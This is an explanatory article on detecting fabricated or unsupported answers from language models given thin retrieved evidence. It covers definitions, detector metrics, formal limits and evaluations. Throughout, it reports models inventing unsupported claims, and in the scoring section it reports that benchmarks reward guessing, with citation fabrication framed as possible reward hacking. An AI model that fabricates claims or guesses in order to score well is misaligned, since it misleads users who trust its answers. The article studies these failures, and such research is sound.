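# Detecting Fabricated Answers from Language Models When the Supporting Evidence Is Thin

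## What it means for evidence to support an answer

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many products give the model web pages, company documents, images or another program's output along with the user's question. Researchers call this material the context. The context often doesn't settle the question, and the model may then fill the gap with invented claims that read like the sourced part of the answer. Detecting such answers means comparing them with the context.

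Suppose a student applying for a two-year UK visa asks a chatbot how much the immigration health surcharge costs and whether healthcare is free after that. The chatbot has only one passage, the fee section of the UK government's page *Pay for UK healthcare as part of your immigration application*. The passage gives a student rate of £776 a year, or £1,552 for a two-year visa, but doesn't mention what the payment covers. A reply that gives only the £1,552 is supported by the passage, though it answers just half the question. A second reply gives the £1,552 and adds that the passage does not settle whether treatment is free, so it abstains on the second half. A third reply is that the student pays £1,552 and then gets all healthcare free, including the dentist. The claim about free healthcare has no basis in the passage. It is also wrong, since UWE Bristol's guide for its students, *Immigration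 Health Surcharge*, lists prescriptions, dental treatment and eye tests among the things patients still pay for.

Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, built a small test from questions like this one and planted such traps in it. Under his strict rules, a model abstains if it says nothing about the uncovered part or says "I don't know". An answer such as "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" does not count as abstaining, because it still makes a claim about X.

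The third reply is unsupported, but whether it is also fabricated depends on the model. An answer is unsupported if at least one of its factual claims does not follow from the context. It is also fabricated if the model has no reliable basis for that claim in its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training without any context. Most studies measure support because a reader can't tell from the text of an answer whether the model had such a basis.

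Most systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component first finds documents related to the question, by matching keywords or by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The system then puts the retrieved text into the model's prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, gives the example of a question about the year of *Brown v. Board of Education*. With retrieval, the model can read the year from a database entry instead of having to rely on its training. Either step can fail. Search tends to rank passages by how closely they resemble the question, and a close match may not answer it. Some systems search several times before answering. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an invented claim from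 an early step can end up in the context for the next one. A check against that later context would find the claim supported.

### Support and truth

Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed that a source P supports a sentence if an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence with "According to P" in front of it. Missing context has to be filled in first, so "He was 25 years old" becomes "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released". A passage that gives Harrison's date of birth and the album's release date supports that sentence, because the reader can work out his age from the two dates.

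So the test allows arithmetic and some background knowledge, though the limit on background knowledge is imprecise. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy only if the reader knows that these films are the trilogy. Small changes in wording can also make an answer unsupported. In Mohammadi's test, evidence that most programmes require an English score of 6.5 does not support the unqualified answer that the required score is 6.5.

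Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out whether the source is right. Truth is a separate matter, and the visa case can fill all four combinations:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Follows from the passage | "You pay £1,552 for two years." | "You pay £1,352 for two years", from a copy of the page with the rate misprinted as £676 |
| Does not follow from the passage | "You still pay for prescriptions." | "The dentist is free too." |

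Studies treat the lower left cell, true but unsupported, differently, which makes them hard to compare. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares each answer with a known correct one, so it counts "you still pay for prescriptions" as correct. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a large set of human-labelled answers, marks it as a hallucination (the field's usual word for invented content), since models often get such details wrong, partly because their training is out of date. It also tags additions that may be true, so that other researchers can count them differently. Mohammadi counts an added claim as a fault even when it is true. FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries described in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), uses the label "benign" where world knowledge supports the addition. *Hallucination-Free?* classifies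 a correct statement as "incomplete" if it has no citation and as "hallucinated" if it cites a case that does not support it, because the citation is itself a false assertion.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, wrote the two standards down formally. Let *a* be an answer, *c* one of its claims and *R* the reference text, and write $R \models c$ where *R* gives enough evidence for *c*. The faithfulness standard marks an answer as hallucinated if

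$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a): R \not\models c,$$

that is, if any claim lacks support. For the factual standard, let *F* be the set of specific claims, such as dates and names, that are false. This standard marks the answer only if

$$\exists c \in \text{claims}(a): c \in F \ \text{ or }\ R \models \neg c,$$

that is, if a claim is specific and false or contradicts the reference. In their setting *R* is a short answer key, presumed right, and the two standards then part ways only over a true addition that the key lacks. With retrieved passages in place of an answer key, they can also part ways in the other direction, over the upper right cell: a faithful copy of a wrong source passes the first standard and fails the second.

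Older terms divide answers differently. Researchers call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source neither supports nor contradicts it. But *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) defines "extrinsic" once as unverifiable from the source and once as unverifiable from either the source or outside knowledge. A true claim that the source doesn't contain is extrinsic only under the first definition.

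### Four kinds of thin evidence

When the evidence needed to answer a question is missing, the search usually still returns something on topic. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of someone asking which laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage about mistyped addresses and moved pages is about 404 errors, but it doesn't help answer that question.

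Partial evidence answers only part of the question, as in the visa case, or answers it too broadly. *CLADE* (2026) tests models on pages that give only the answer's broader category. The 7–8-billion-parameter models in its main comparison abstained less often on these pages than on pages with no relevant information, so models may be less likely to abstain when they have a little evidence than when they have none.

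Ambiguous evidence fits more than one answer, because passages disagree or because a name could refer to two people or places.

The last kind is a single misleading source that nothing else in the context contradicts. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, took a passage that says who sang a certain song, changed the singer's name from Tami Lynn to Anne Archer, and placed the altered passage among four others that do not contain the answer. "Anne Archer" then passes the according-to test. In the first three kinds, an invented answer lacks support, so a perfect comparison of the answer with the context would expose it. Here the context supports the wrong answer, so detecting the error requires something from outside the context, such as a second source or the model's own parametric knowledge.

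Evidence is not thin just because it includes some irrelevant passages. Setiawan also tested a mixture of three passages that contain the answer and two that don't, and the question can still be answered from that mixture.

### Sufficient context

A system can check for missing, partial or ambiguous evidence before the model starts to answer. Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient for a question if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context. To be plausible, an answer must be of the right kind, such as a location for a question about a birthplace. A context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory is insufficient.

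Sufficiency resembles entailment, the relation in which one text, if true, makes another true. An entailment test checks whether the context establishes that a given *A* answers *Q*, while a sufficiency test checks only whether the context establishes some answer. A context that entails a given answer is therefore sufficient, but a sufficient context may not entail the answer in the answer key. For example, two people may share a name, and the context may describe one while the answer key refers to the other. Testing for sufficiency is much more practical because a system in use has no answer key but can still judge sufficiency from the question and the passages.

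The drawback of this test is that a context containing a wrong answer can count as sufficient, as the Anne Archer passage does. Joren and colleagues accept this deliberately because whoever applies the test in a live system does not know the true answer, and answer keys also contain mistakes.

Two of the paper's examples show how strict the definition is. The first asks where Bob was born. If the context contains only the fact that Bob's mother was born in New York, it is insufficient. If it instead identifies Bob's mother as Alice and adds that all of Alice's children were born in New York, it is sufficient, because a reader can combine the two facts without inventing a link. Researchers call such questions multi-hop. The second example asks what country Ali lives in. The context "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because Paris could be in France or Texas. It becomes sufficient with the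 added fact that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, because no train runs there from Texas. This inference uses geography that the context does not contain, so here too the definition relies on a shared sense of what everyone knows.

Sufficiency is a yes-or-no label for the whole question. The visa passage is insufficient, even though a good reply can use it for half the answer. Mohammadi responds to this problem by scoring each part separately. The label also doesn't determine whether the answer is correct. A model can misread a sufficient context, and the leading models that Joren and colleagues tested still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient.

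### Scoring a detector

A detector typically gives each answer a risk score and flags answers that score above a threshold its operator chooses. *Recall* is the share of unsupported answers that the detector flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged answers that are unsupported. Many papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, or balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of supported answers that the detector does not flag. All four measures depend on the threshold.

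AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that the detector scores a random unsupported answer as riskier than a random supported one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score below 0.5 means the detector tends to rank supported answers as riskier. Because AUROC compares one answer of each kind, it does not depend on how common each kind is. It is therefore useful for comparing detectors, though a poor guide to how many flags will be correct. *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026) warns that AUROC can look too optimistic when faults are rare, and also reports the area under the precision-recall curve.

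On that second measure, a random detector's score equals the share of faults in the data, so a score can mislead unless it is compared with that share. In *External Observers* the faults are the tokens at which an invention begins, which make up 2.4% of all tokens in the main dataset, so a score of 0.362 is about fifteen times a random detector's 0.024. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests models that answer questions about medical images. One method scored 73% on this measure for the model MedGemma-4B, but a random detector would have scored 76.5%, the share of that model's answers that were hallucinated. The method's AUROC was 0.37, which is also worse than guessing.

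Calibration measures how closely a detector's risk scores match the share of answers that are actually unsupported. If a detector gives a hundred answers a risk of 80% and only sixty turn out to be unsupported, its scores are 20 percentage points too high for those answers. *HalluScan* (2026) defines the expected calibration error as the average of these gaps across ten score bins, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. A detector can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated, since halving all its scores would leave its AUROC unchanged.

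A system can also use the score to decide when to abstain. *Coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and *selective accuracy* is the share of those answers that are correct. Suppose a system answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it withholds the 40 riskiest answers, 30 of which are wrong, coverage drops to 60% and selective accuracy rises to 50 out of 60, or 83%, but the system also withholds ten correct answers. Setiawan separately measures how often a model answers when it should abstain and how often it abstains on questions that it demonstrably can answer. Selective accuracy as Joren and colleagues use it counts only whether an answer is correct, so a lucky guess raises it as much as a sourced answer does.

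### The same detector on two sets of 1,000 answers

How useful a detector is depends heavily on the share of answers that are unsupported to begin with, the base rate. Take a detector that catches 90% of unsupported answers and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones, and run it on 1,000 answers:

| | 5% unsupported | 70% unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported answers flagged | 45 of 50 | 630 of 700 |
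| Supported answers flagged by mistake | 95 of 950 | 30 of 300 |
| Share of flags that are right | 45 of 140 (32%) | 630 of 660 (95%) |
| Unsupported share of the answers that pass | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 70 of 340 (21%) |

The AUROC is 0.90 in both columns if we treat the flag as a two-valued score and count ties as half. In the left column, two out of three flags are false alarms, but an answer that passes is almost always fine. In the right column, nearly every flag is correct, but about one in five of the answers that pass will mislead a user who trusts them.

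Both columns have rough counterparts in practice. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6% to 21% for a selection of that period's models when they were given the source text. When the material left part of a question uncovered, the two models in Mohammadi's test made an unsupported claim on 71% and 90% of the uncovered parts. The rate per whole answer would differ. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material reduced these figures to 0% and 6%, so changing the prompt can move a system from one column to the other while the detector stays the same.

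Benchmarks mostly fall in between. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% to 50% of answers were hallucinated in four question-answering sets. The 35% in the paper's own set is partly due to the selection of questions on which a model's answer had little overlap with the correct one. A precision figure from such a set does not carry over to a product with a different base rate. Thin evidence pushes the base rate towards the right-hand column. There, a detector with the same 10% false-alarm rate would have to catch about 98% of unsupported answers for only 5% of the answers it passes to be unsupported.

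## Formal results on what can be detected

The cheapest risk score comes from the model that wrote the answer. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns each token a probability, so a detector can flag answers whose tokens had low probability. Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole answer *a* given the question *q* and the context *c*, written $P(a \mid q, c)$. Perplexity averages the same numbers over the *N* tokens, so that long answers do not look worse merely for being long:

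$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\log P(a \mid q, c)\right)$$

This probability measures how predictable the answer is. An answer can be predictable because the context contains it, or because the model met it many times in training. If the context has no bearing on the answer, only training is left, and

$$P(a \mid q, c) \approx P(a \mid q).$$

Suppose a model gives the following probabilities, with each answer treated as a single token:

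| Question | Passage | Answer | Probability without passage | Probability with passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester United's stadium | History of the club's shirts | Old Trafford | 0.95 | 0.95 | No, but true |
| A village club's ground | "The club plays at Mill Lane" | Mill Lane | 0.001 | 0.80 | Yes |
| Another village club's ground | History of the club's shirts | Recreation Ground | 0.30 | 0.30 | No, fabricated |

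A detector that treats low probability as risk correctly ranks "Recreation Ground" as riskier than "Mill Lane", but it ranks "Old Trafford" as the safest answer, although nothing in the passage supports it. The AUROC for these three answers is 0.5, no better than guessing. The score does help to separate what the model remembers well from what it makes up, but it doesn't check whether the passage supports an answer. *When Does Uncertainty Measure RAG Hallucination Risk?* (2026) likewise argues that such scores work only if the context holds enough evidence to lower the probability of unsupported content. Its tests include cases where perplexity ranked answers backwards.

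One possible fix is to compare the answer's probability with and without the passage. The passage makes "Mill Lane" 800 times more likely, while the shirt history leaves the probability of "Old Trafford" unchanged. But this comparison measures how much a passage influences the answer, not whether it supports the answer. A passage that does name Old Trafford might raise its probability only from 0.95 to 0.99, which is hard to tell from no change. A report of a cup final at Wembley might raise the probability of "Wembley" as an answer to the stadium question from 0.01 to 0.20 without supporting it.

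### Five conditions on uncertainty

*Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG* (Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi, 2025) sets out how an uncertainty score should change when a model receives context. Let $r_1$ and $U_1$ be the model's answer and its uncertainty without context, and let $r_2$ and $U_2$ be its answer and uncertainty with context. Write $r_1 \equiv r_2$ if the answers mean the same, $c \models r$ if a person could infer from the context $c$ that $r$ is correct, $c \perp r$ if a person could infer that it is incorrect, and $c \mathbin{\#} r$ if a person could infer neither. In the table, the question is the name of Manchester United's stadium, and the context in the first four rows names Old Trafford.

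| Condition | In symbols | Answer without → with context | Uncertainty should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positively consistent | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ | Old Trafford → Old Trafford | fall |
| Negatively consistent | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ | Wembley → Wembley | rise |
| Positively changed | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \perp r_1,\ c \models r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 > U_2$ | Wembley → Old Trafford | fall |
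| Negatively changed | $r_1 \not\equiv r_2,\ c \models r_1,\ c \perp r_2 \Rightarrow U_1 < U_2$ | Old Trafford → Wembley | rise |
| Neutrally consistent | $r_1 \equiv r_2,\ c \mathbin{\#} r_1 \Rightarrow U_1 \approx U_2$ | Old Trafford → Old Trafford, with a passage on something else | stay about the same |

The framework assumes that the context is factually correct and does not contradict itself about the question. An answer that the context entails is then true, and one that it contradicts is false. The two "changed" conditions follow if every false answer should have higher uncertainty than every true one. This premise is demanding because a score that met it would have an AUROC of 1. The three "consistent" conditions rest on intuition.

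Soudani and colleagues tested seven uncertainty scores on Llama2-chat 7B and Mistral-7B, two models that were already old in 2025. They used 3,000 questions each from NQ-open, TriviaQA and PopQA. Some scores used token probabilities. Others compared ten sampled answers, and one of these, EigV, roughly counts the different meanings among the answers. Almost any context made the models look more certain. On PopQA, Mistral's average EigV fell from 4.18 without a document to 1.08 with one, whether the document was relevant or irrelevant.

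The scores generally met the two "positive" conditions and broke the two "negative" ones. With Llama2-chat, PopQA and an ordinary search component, EigV moved the right way in 93% of positively changed cases but in only 21% of negatively changed and 7% of negatively consistent cases. However, the test counted an answer as contradicted whenever it differed from the answer key, even if the retrieved passage was irrelevant to the question and so gave no reason for uncertainty to rise. When the researchers supplied a relevant document by hand, none of the seven scores fell significantly in the negatively consistent cases, though none rose either. In the negatively changed cases, five still fell significantly. The best-supported finding is therefore that scores drop when a model switches from a right answer to a wrong one.

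Results on the neutrally consistent condition were mixed. For Llama2-chat, only two of the seven scores even partly met it. Mistral's scores all met it on PopQA but not on the other two datasets. When Llama2-chat kept its answer despite being given an irrelevant document, most scores rose slightly, so the equality $P(a \mid q, c) \approx P(a \mid q)$ holds only approximately in practice.

### What the calibration function adds

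The same paper proposes a correction that multiplies the uncertainty score by a factor:

$$U_2^{\text{cal}} = (k_4 - \alpha)\,U_2, \qquad \alpha = k_1 E(r_1, r_2) + k_2 R(c, q, r_1) + k_3 R(c, q, r_2)$$

*E* measures whether the two answers agree, and *R* measures how well the context supports an answer. The most successful version computed *R* with MiniCheck, a small model trained to check sentences against a source. A search on 300 validation questions per set gave the weights $k_1 = k_2 = 0.05$, $k_3 = 0.90$ and $k_4 = 1.20$.

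If MiniCheck gave exactly 1 for support and 0 otherwise, the factor would be 0.20 when the model keeps an answer that the passage supports, 0.30 when it switches to a supported answer, and 1.15 or 1.20 when the passage does not support its answer. Nearly all the adjustment therefore comes from separately checking the answer against the context, which adds the information that the model's own probabilities lack.

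Across four scores and three question sets, this version raised AUROC for Llama2-chat by 2.7 to 9.8 percentage points. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of semantic entropy, which measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, rose from 0.734 to 0.798. A version that took *R* from the change in token probabilities when the context is added did much worse and lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three sets. AUROC rose as scores met more of the conditions, which Soudani and colleagues treat as evidence for the conditions. But they chose the weights to improve both at once, so the two were likely to rise together. These AUROCs also measure how well a score separates correct from incorrect answers, rather than supported from unsupported ones.

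### Thin evidence and the trustworthy-context assumption

The two assumptions together imply that a supported answer is true, which is not so when a single source is misleading. If a model reads Setiawan's passage with the altered singer's name and switches from the right singer to the wrong one, the switch meets the definition of "positively changed". The model's uncertainty should then fall, and the calibration function would cut it to about 30%. If the model instead keeps the right answer, the "negatively consistent" condition requires its uncertainty to rise. A score that obeys the conditions would therefore favour the wrong answer. The conditions give no guidance when passages disagree with each other, because disagreement breaks the second assumption.

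An uninformative context breaks neither assumption, but the conditions concern whether the answer is correct, not whether the context supports it. If a model answers "Old Trafford" when given a history of the club's shirts, the neutrally consistent condition requires its uncertainty to stay the same, so the score alone doesn't show that the answer lacks support. No condition covers the case where a model is given an irrelevant passage and changes its answer to something the passage doesn't contain either, although the new answer is clearly unsupported. The paper's test for use without an answer key has a similar gap, because it counts a passage as supporting any answer the passage doesn't contradict.

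### Learning from true statements alone

A detector could instead learn from examples what is true. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, asked when this is possible if the detector has unlimited time and computing power. They model a possible world as the set of statements true in it. The detector has a list of possible worlds $L_1, L_2, \ldots$ but does not know which one is the actual world, *K*. It receives the statements in *K* one by one, in any order and possibly with repeats, and can check whether any statement is in *G*, the set of statements the language model produces. After each example, it guesses whether *G* contains anything false. It succeeds if, from some point on, all its guesses are right.

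Their first theorem is that such a detector exists exactly when an algorithm could work out from the same examples which world is the actual one. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin studied that problem from the 1960s on, and it is unsolvable for most collections of worlds. An example in Gold's style numbers all statements 1, 2, 3 and so on. In one possible world they are all true, and in world *n* only statements 1 to *n* are. The language model produces every statement, so it hallucinates in every world except the one where all of them are true. If the detector is shown statement 1 over and over, it must eventually raise an alarm, because the actual world could be world 1. It is then shown statement 2 until it raises an alarm again, then statement 3, and so on. The full list contains every statement, so the model was never wrong, yet the detector never stops raising false alarms.

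The proof has two directions. Given an algorithm that identifies the world, the detector compares more and more of the model's statements with the algorithm's guess once that guess settles. Given a detector, one can identify the world by treating each candidate world as a language model's output. The examples eventually rule out every candidate that omits a true statement, and the detector rules out every candidate that contains a false one. The answer is the first candidate on the list that passes both tests.

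From true examples alone, a detector can never distinguish a false statement from a true one it has not yet received. Labelled false examples remove this limitation. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a true or false label, it can raise an alarm whenever a statement labelled false is also in *G*, the set of statements the model produces. This method never raises a false alarm, and it finds any false statement in *G* after finitely many steps.

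Karbasi and colleagues connect this to the practical success of training with human feedback, but the theorem is about what a detector must be given. They leave open how many labels are enough and what effect wrong labels have. The setting also has no questions or context, and the detector classifies the whole model instead of a single answer. The impossibility result does not apply to checking an answer against a retrieved passage, because there the detector is given the reference text. It is relevant to any attempt to learn truth in general from a collection of correct text.

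### Writing errors and recognising them

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, connect how often a model writes errors with how well its probabilities identify them. Divide all plausible texts into a set *V* of valid ones and a set *E* of errors, and assume that the training text, with distribution *p*, contains no errors. The trained model has its own distribution $\hat{p}$, and its error rate is $\text{err} = \hat{p}(E)$. Now use the model as a classifier. Draw half the test texts from *p* and half at random from *E*, and accept a text as valid if $\hat{p}(x) > 1/|E|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of texts this "is-it-valid" test gets wrong, then

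$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where *δ* is the gap between the probability that $\hat{p}$ and *p* give to the set of accepted texts.

The proof treats accepted and rejected texts separately. Each error that the classifier wrongly accepts adds $1/(2|E|)$ to the classification error, but the model writes it with probability above $1/|E|$, at least twice as much. The valid texts that the classifier wrongly rejects add half their probability under *p*. The total probability the model gives to rejected texts is within *δ* of the total under *p*. The valid texts among them receive at most $|V|/|E|$ from the model, and errors receive the rest.

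If a model must give a date for a birthday that never appeared in training, and it spreads its probability evenly over 365 days, each date's probability falls below the threshold of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and is wrong half the time. The bound on the model's error rate is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{364}$, or 99.7%, almost exactly the true rate of 364/365.

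A second theorem shows that, for random facts of this kind, the error rate is at least roughly the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. It extends a result from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), by Kalai and Vempala, to models that receive questions and can abstain. The bound uses facts seen once because their number indicates how many more were never seen. If 20% of birthday examples contain a fact that appears only once, the minimum error rate is about 19% with a billion training examples but only 8% with a million, because the bound subtracts a correction term that shrinks slowly as the number of examples grows.

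Both bounds apply to a model after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pretraining tends to make *δ* small, since a model with a large *δ* could improve its predictions just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can increase *δ*. The paper reprints OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

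The is-it-valid test is a likelihood detector that accepts an answer when the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The inequality also implies that a calibrated model that rarely writes errors must classify well on this test. But the test uses errors drawn at random. In practice, a detector is applied to errors the model actually wrote, often because they had high probability, and it misses every error above the threshold. A version of the theorem that includes prompts also covers retrieved passages, but it has the same limitation.

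### Scoring that rewards guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after the later training meant to stop it because most benchmarks reward guessing. These benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Abstaining always scores zero, while some answer has at least a small chance of being right, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave only partial credit. The argument also holds for RAG systems, since the grading still rewards a guess when the search fails. Thin evidence increases the incentive to guess. The leading models that Joren and colleagues tested were often right even with insufficient context, and a model that always abstained in those cases would lose the points for those correct answers.

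The proposed remedy is to set a threshold $t$, subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each error, and state the penalty in the question. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has an expected score of $p - (1-p)\,t/(1-t)$, which is above zero only if $p > t$. With a threshold of 75%, the penalty is three points.

The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested the effect on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 short factual questions. As a simple safeguard, each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent.

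| Mean score, without → with safeguard | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Errors cost one point, scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard for all four models. Applying a penalty matters more here than announcing it. With an unstated penalty of one point per error, the safeguard also raised every model's score, including GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.28. With a penalty of three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than never answering. The experiment shows that accuracy scores can lead developers to choose models that guess. It did not include training models under different scoring, so it can't show how much fabrication the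 scoring causes.

### Replies

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation. They argue that a transformer, the network design behind these models, must always produce a continuation and has no internal way to detect when its text lacks a factual basis. Its probabilities reflect how common a pattern is, so rewards can change how often it abstains but cannot teach it when to abstain. Their evidence comes from the Licensing Oracle, an external program that checks claims against a structured database of facts and forces the model to abstain when a claim fails. They report that the abstentions were always justified.

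The likelihood argument supports part of this, since a high probability does not prove that a claim is supported. But in Mohammadi's test, adding one sentence to the prompt removed nearly all the unsupported claims, which fits poorly with the claim that prompting cannot solve the problem. The oracle's record also depends on its database, and where evidence is thin there may be no database that settles the question. The reply also addresses only half of what Kalai and colleagues argue. They trace the origin of hallucinations to the statistics of pretraining and use incentives to explain why hallucinations persist.

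Whether hallucination is inevitable depends on whether a model may abstain. In *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the paper, OpenAI argues that hallucination is not inevitable because models can decline to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows a limit on what abstention can achieve. In some areas of mathematics, no algorithm can answer every question correctly, so a program forced to answer them all must sometimes be wrong. A program allowed to abstain can avoid every error, but for some pairs of question sets, no error-free program can answer every question in both. The result gives no estimate of how often real systems face such questions.

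*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) accepts the incentive argument but points out that it rests on two causes, a model's inability to recall a fact and the reward for not abstaining, without an experiment to separate them. The paper compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall the fact in both cases, but the honest answer differs, so a difference in the model's behaviour cannot be due to recall alone.

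## Tests of whether the evidence is sufficient

A sufficiency test doesn't use the answer, so the answering model's misplaced confidence can't distort the result. Joren and colleagues built such a test by prompting a general-purpose language model to label each context sufficient or insufficient.

The prompt contains the question, the passages and a date for the question. The model first lists the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the question and any arithmetic. It then answers them one by one, writes an explanation and outputs 1 or 0. The prompt includes one worked example, which asks when the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. The passage names the British Railways Board as the publisher and states that it operated from 1963 to 2001, so the label is 1.

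To check the rater, the researchers labelled 115 question-and-context pairs by hand, without using model answers or answer keys. They drew the questions from four public datasets and made the task hard by adding passages that were closely related to the question but did not answer it. In the table, recall is the share of sufficient contexts that a method labels "sufficient", and precision is the share of its "sufficient" labels that are correct.

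| Method | Needs the correct answer? | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro with the worked example | No | 93.0% | 93.5% | 93.5% |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | No | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro without the example | No | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | Yes | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% |
| Searching the context for the answer's wording | Yes | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% |

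The entailment model did worse than the raters even though it was given the correct answer. Its cut-off was also set using the same 115 cases, which inflates its score. When it labeled a context sufficient, it was nearly always right, but it missed 27% of the sufficient ones. Some misses are expected because a context can establish a different answer from the one in the answer key.

The sample is small, at 115 cases. The 93% accuracy means 107 were correct, which is compatible with a true accuracy of about 87% to 96%. The benefit of the worked example is a difference of seven cases.

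### What models from 2024 did with insufficient context

Joren and colleagues then used the rater to label three larger question sets. It rated the context insufficient for 22.6% of questions in FreshQA, where people had picked web pages to support each answer. The share was about 56% in HotpotQA and 55.4% in Musique, whose questions chain together two to four simpler ones. Allowing 10,000 tokens of context instead of 6,000 made almost no difference.

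The Musique figure is odd because the researchers used the subset that the dataset's creators classify as answerable. Either many of these questions can't be answered from their passages, or the rater overlooks chains of facts. The rater's 93% accuracy doesn't show which is true, since none of the 115 hand-labelled cases came from Musique or HotpotQA.

Adding context made models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without context and 52% with it, Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o fell from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may make a model more confident, but abstention should fall anyway when the passages are useful. Gemini's 100% is its rate on FreshQA, where answers change over time and 77.4% of the contexts were sufficient. A model that abstained exactly when the context was insufficient would have abstained on about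 23% of those questions, close to Gemini's 18.6%.

It is more informative to look at sufficient and insufficient contexts separately. The hand-labelled cases are best for this, because their labels don't depend on the rater:

| Correct / abstained / wrong (%) | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
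| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8 / 4.8 / 17.5 | 7.7 / 73.1 / 19.2 |
| Gemma 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

All five models abstained on at least half of the cases with insufficient context, but gave wrong answers to between 15% and 40% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most reliable model when the context was sufficient, but its rate of wrong answers was more than ten times as high when the context was insufficient.

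Rashtchian and Juan report a starker result for Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% wrongly with insufficient context. However, the first percentage covers a whole question set, while the second covers only the questions whose retrieved context was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the context may not account for the whole rise.

On the three larger sets, the leading models were often right despite insufficient context, which is the 35–62% mentioned earlier. GPT-4o, for example, was right on 44% of such questions in FreshQA and 61% in Musique. Joren and colleagues think that the models mostly knew these answers from training, but many correct answers remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without any context. They looked through examples and found several other reasons:

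- Some questions have only two possible answers, such as whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, so a guess is often right.
- Some contexts supply one part of a chain and the model supplies the rest. One question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passages say that this is a video game and that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, and the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.
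- Some questions are ambiguous, and the model happens to pick the intended meaning.
- Some contexts require so much cross-referencing that the rater calls them insufficient, but the model manages it anyway.
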